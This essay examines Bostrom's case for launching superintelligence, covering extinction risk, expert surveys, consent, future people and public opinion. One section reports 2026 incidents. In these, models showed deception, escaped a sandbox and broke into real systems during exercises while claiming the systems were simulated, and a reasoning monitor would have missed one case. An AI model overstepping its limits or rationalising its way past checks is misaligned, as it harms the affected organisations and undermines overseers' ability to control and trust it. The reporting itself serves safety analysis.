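People can benefit from a superintelligence's cures only if it doesn't kill them first. The size of the benefits affects how much risk might be worth taking, but it isn't evidence of how much risk there is, just as a patient's reasons for wanting an operation aren't evidence of the surgeon's skill.

Suppose a successful superintelligence would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 60, and a failed one would kill everyone at once. Two advisers accept these figures but disagree about the chance of failure. The first puts it at 10%, expects a launch to give people an average of 54 years, and recommends it. The second puts it at 50%, expects an average of 30 years, and recommends never launching. If success would instead give people 100 years because of better cures, both would recommend a launch, but the second would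 still expect a 50% chance that everyone dies.

A government that thinks the two advisers equally likely to be right should put the risk at 30%. Launching would then give people an average of 42 years, barely more than the 40 years they have already. If the government could first find out which adviser was right, it would launch only if the risk was 10%, and the average would rise to 47 years. Finding out would add an average of five years of life per person, a quarter of what the cures would add.

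Bostrom's models take the risk as an input, so they do not contradict the view that the benefits leave the question of safety open. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But people who quote his results without the risk estimates behind them turn a conditional claim into a recommendation.

### What developers learned about their models in 2026

Nobody can measure how dangerous a machine is before it exists, but developers can check whether current methods make today's models behave as intended. In 2026, the two leading companies both found serious failures.

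On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Customers want persistence in an AI that works alone for hours, but a persistent AI is also more likely to look for ways round an obstacle put there on purpose.

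OpenAI was already being more careful by then. In August it paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run untested models (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds a second reason for concern, early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's risk framework.

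The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging in one way, because OpenAI found a problem in testing and acted on it. Bostrom says testing is useless unless decision-makers act on the results. Anthropic's tests, however, missed a similarly serious problem.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation it concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

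The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model at various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet fresh copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence separately, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could apparently work out that the systems were real, but was less likely to do so when that conclusion would have ended its task.

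Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done, so none of this resembles an AI plotting to take over the world. The company's limited ability to detect misbehaviour is more worrying. Its tests before release gave no warning of anything this severe, and it could not find a single cause in the training. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen would have caught the behaviour. But a newer monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would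 have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated.

The configuration error also cannot explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate one, reported by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

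Studying a model's internal activity might reveal things that its words and actions do not. Anthropic's researchers also tried this with Mythos 5, but they found only weak signs that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. A developer cannot determine from such weak signs whether a model's statements are sincere.

Test quality matters a great deal. The table shows the probability that an AI is unsafe even though it passed, assuming that a safe AI always passes.

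| Chance that the AI is unsafe before the test | Test catches 90% of unsafe AIs | Test catches 50% | Test catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 47% |

A good test can reduce the chance of disaster from one in two to one in eleven, while a poor one barely changes it. Ending ageing would be equally valuable in either case.

Developers rely on more than one test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, including containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company, and guarding against misuse after release. These layers suit today's models, whose mistakes people can usually notice and correct, but a superintelligence might get past all of them at once.

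Anthropic and OpenAI both say that safety work needs more time. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable way to pace development. OpenAI promises to advocate for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and cites its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution". Both companies expect enormous benefits from AI, but they don't treat those benefits as a sufficient reason to develop it at full speed.

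### What experts think the risk is

The 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite for its forecasts of AI progress also included questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different groups of respondents received differently worded questions. The respondents had published in leading AI journals or conferences and made up about 15% of the researchers invited.

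| What might cause this outcome | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be a more likely cause than AI advances overall. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median estimate twice as high. Many of the answers must be rough guesses that depend on the wording.

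The choice between the median and the average could decide when to launch. In Bostrom's model, with the current world death rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch is best if the risk is below about 6%. Someone who relied on the median of 5% would therefore launch at once, while someone who used the average of 16% would wait more than nine years. The average is the better guide for anyone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because the minority who expect disaster might be correct. Neither figure fits the model exactly, because the survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction and was not about a superintelligence launched today.

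Forecasters in a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much lower figures. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at about 0.4%. But the superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. People who underestimate how fast AI will advance may also underestimate its danger, although the superforecasters' mistake about mathematics does not prove that their extinction forecast is wrong.

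Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, and nobody knows how much those incidents should change the estimates. Amodei is sceptical of predictions of doom that rest on theory. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that people who do not build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out wrong. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies that nobody denies the complications, and that Amodei should give a concrete reason to expect them to work in humanity's favour. Häggström is right that complexity alone is no reason for a low estimate. The security incidents, for example, were an unwelcome surprise to Anthropic.

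### Future people

Bostrom's calculations count only people alive today. Häggström finds this startling because Bostrom's earlier work helped make the far future a central concern of ethics. He also suspects that the restriction lets Bostrom disown any reckless policy that others base on the paper.

Bostrom has responded to such criticism by saying that philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and that this view might be one of several represented in a "moral parliament". He adds that real governments come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. For example, they spend far more on amenities for the living than on preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to later generations.

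Governments do tend to care less about future people, but that is different from not caring whether there are any. If a virus made everyone infertile but otherwise left them healthy, prosperous and content until they died, almost any politician would call it one of the worst disasters in history, yet a calculation that counts only how long and how well existing people live would show no loss. Extending Bostrom's own model to future people shows that even moderate concern for them can nearly double the best waiting time.

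### What living people care about

The future can still matter on a person-affecting view, because many living people care about it. They may want their children to have children, their language and customs to survive, or the world to remain understandable to them. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to cancel out, and he thinks a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis. But existing people have that wish, so a calculation on their behalf should include it.

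The table gives the highest risk at which launching superintelligence now is better than never launching it. This limit depends on how much an average person values humanity's survival, measured in years of their own life. The table assumes that humanity would survive without superintelligence.

| Value placed on humanity's survival | If success gives people 60 years | If success gives people 1,400 years |
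|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 97% |
| 40 years | 20% | 94% |
| 400 years | 4% | 76% |
| 1,400 years | 1% | 49% |

An ordinary degree of concern for humanity is enough to change the decision when the expected benefit is modest, but the concern must be very strong when people expect to live 1,400 years. Nobody has measured these values reliably, and Häggström doubts that Bostrom's model describes how ordinary people think at all. If someone asked them what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, he expects that most would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

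A defender of the model might answer that people are confused and would want the gamble if they thought about it properly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects a version that accepts a 95% risk of killing everyone for a chance at very long lives. His objection is reasonable, but first reactions are a poor guide to what people would want after reflection. Many patients, for example, dread an operation that they later agree to.

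Bostrom's model also leaves out fates worse than death. The people who control a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude because some people enjoy power over others, even if machines did all the useful work. Suppose such a life lasted 1,400 years, and each year were as bad as a year after a successful launch would be good. Each percentage point of probability for that outcome would then cancel the benefit of a percentage point of probability for success. Bostrom points out that people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, but this is a reason to tolerate more risk only if their lives would be worth living.

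### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below about 97%. A footnote allows the figure to be read more generally as the expected share of humanity that dies. Some readers have seen a disturbing implication in this. Suppose somebody offered to kill 97% of people today and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, roughly eight billion people would die and 250 million would live for centuries. The average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the present 40, so the deal would raise life expectancy even though nearly everyone would consider it monstrous.

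Bostrom's gamble looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's future. The 250 million survivors of the deal could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive.

Bostrom replies that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, and he developed the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also sees moral differences between killing people and allowing technology to advance. Killing people may be worse, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery that chose the victims at random would give everyone the same chance but very unequal results, and some people object to unequal results even when the chances are equal.

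The later models reduce the problem but don't remove it. In one of them, the best choice is to launch at a risk of about 19%. The equivalent deal would kill that share of the world's population, some 1.5 billion people, so that the rest could live much longer, and most people would refuse that too.

The difference between killing and allowing to die is a better defence, but it doesn't fit the case perfectly. Like the makers of a vaccine that kills one patient in a million, the makers of a superintelligence would not intend anyone's death. But they would be doing more than allowing deaths, since the danger would come from a machine they had built and switched on.

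Equality is a weaker defence. Extinction is hardly better than a disaster with survivors just because it leaves nobody worse off than anyone else. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

### Consent

Bostrom's paper compares superintelligence to surgery but, as Häggström points out, does not discuss consent. Surgeons may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. Informed consent was already central to Häggström's 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. Requiring everyone's consent, he says, would amount to a blanket prohibition.

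A majority vote to launch a superintelligence differs from a patient's consent to surgery, because the patient accepts a risk only for himself, while a launch would also endanger people who had not agreed to it. If five billion people voted for a launch and three billion against, the launch would put the three billion at risk against their will. A closer comparison is with democracies, which do expose dissenting minorities to risks, for instance by building nuclear power stations. But many democracies require more than a simple majority for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as changing the constitution.

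People who are old or seriously ill can object that they never consented to a delay. If superintelligence could save them, they might die because of a ban that lasts until most of the world agrees. This is a serious complaint, but their claim to rescue is limited by the risk to everyone else. Similarly, a dying man may ask his doctors to try a dangerous drug on him only if it could not kill everybody else in the hospital.

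The consent would also have to be informed. Some experts put the risk below 1% and others above 95%, and until researchers narrow that range, even an enthusiastic majority would be guessing. Häggström's condition therefore requires better evidence about safety that most of the world's people can understand and trust.

### Slower routes to the same benefits

Launching superintelligence now looks best when the only alternative is to let everyone alive today die of old age. Critics complain that Bostrom examines safety progress in detail but gives no probability that medicine will cure ageing without superintelligence in the next 20, 30 or 40 years. Including one would lower the highest tolerable risk in the simple model from 97% to 87% if each person had a 10% chance of reaching 1,400 years of life by a slower route, and to 49% if the chance were 50%.

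Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. But he notes that progress has been slow, and that treatments would have to reach billions of people to change the calculation much.

Another suggestion is cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years should find even a small chance of revival attractive, and freezing a body endangers nobody else. Bostrom thinks there is some chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough. Yet hardly anyone signs up, and he considers the social obstacles formidable. Freezing also cuts people off from their families and their time, and nobody would be left to revive them if civilisation collapsed in the meantime.

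That danger applies to every slow route, since a war or an engineered pandemic could strike while people wait for safer cures. Taking a slower route also does not have to mean giving up superintelligence permanently. Bostrom points out that even if people stopped dying, they might still want to launch it eventually to improve their lives. They could then wait until the risk was very low.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

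In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The *Statement* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of others signed within days.

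The statement says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and it would not ban them. Its two conditions for lifting the prohibition on superintelligence are scientific agreement on safety and public support, and neither depends on how large the benefits would be. A cure for every disease would not lift the prohibition if scientists still disagreed about safety, although it might help to win over the public.

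Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, criticised the statement as too vague to turn into law. He also argued that scientists could hardly prove a superintelligence safe without building one, so a prohibition would in practice require an officially approved institution to develop it. Such an institution would have enormous power and no legal competitors, much like the single monitored project that MIRI's researchers suggest as a way to end their own ban.

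Regulators can approve a nuclear reactor's design before it starts up because they can rely on well-understood physics and decades of experience with similar reactors. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, and Anthropic's experience suggests that tests of a model may not reliably predict even that model's behavior outside the tests. The first condition may therefore be impossible to meet for a long time. Signatories would consider that a good reason for the prohibition, while people who think the risk is small would see the prohibition as in effect permanent.

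The statement also gives no figure for the level of risk that "safely" allows. A scientist who cares only about people alive today might accept a risk that a colleague who counts future generations would reject, even if they agreed on the evidence and the probability.

### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults along with the statement. In the poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute has a stake in the result, and the 64% includes both people who would accept a safe superintelligence and people who would not accept any.

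Other pollsters have found similar views on pace. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* shows that the concern persisted in October 2026.

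These polls are good evidence that Americans have not agreed to a race, but they do not show what people would choose if they understood the trade-off. None asked respondents to weigh a stated risk of extinction against a cure for ageing. A 75-year-old who wants AI to slow down because it threatens her grandson's job might answer that question differently.

Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, and Häggström's condition concerns everyone. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 39% of Americans thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia. A worldwide vote could turn out quite differently from an American one, although approval of translation apps and chatbots is not consent to superintelligence.
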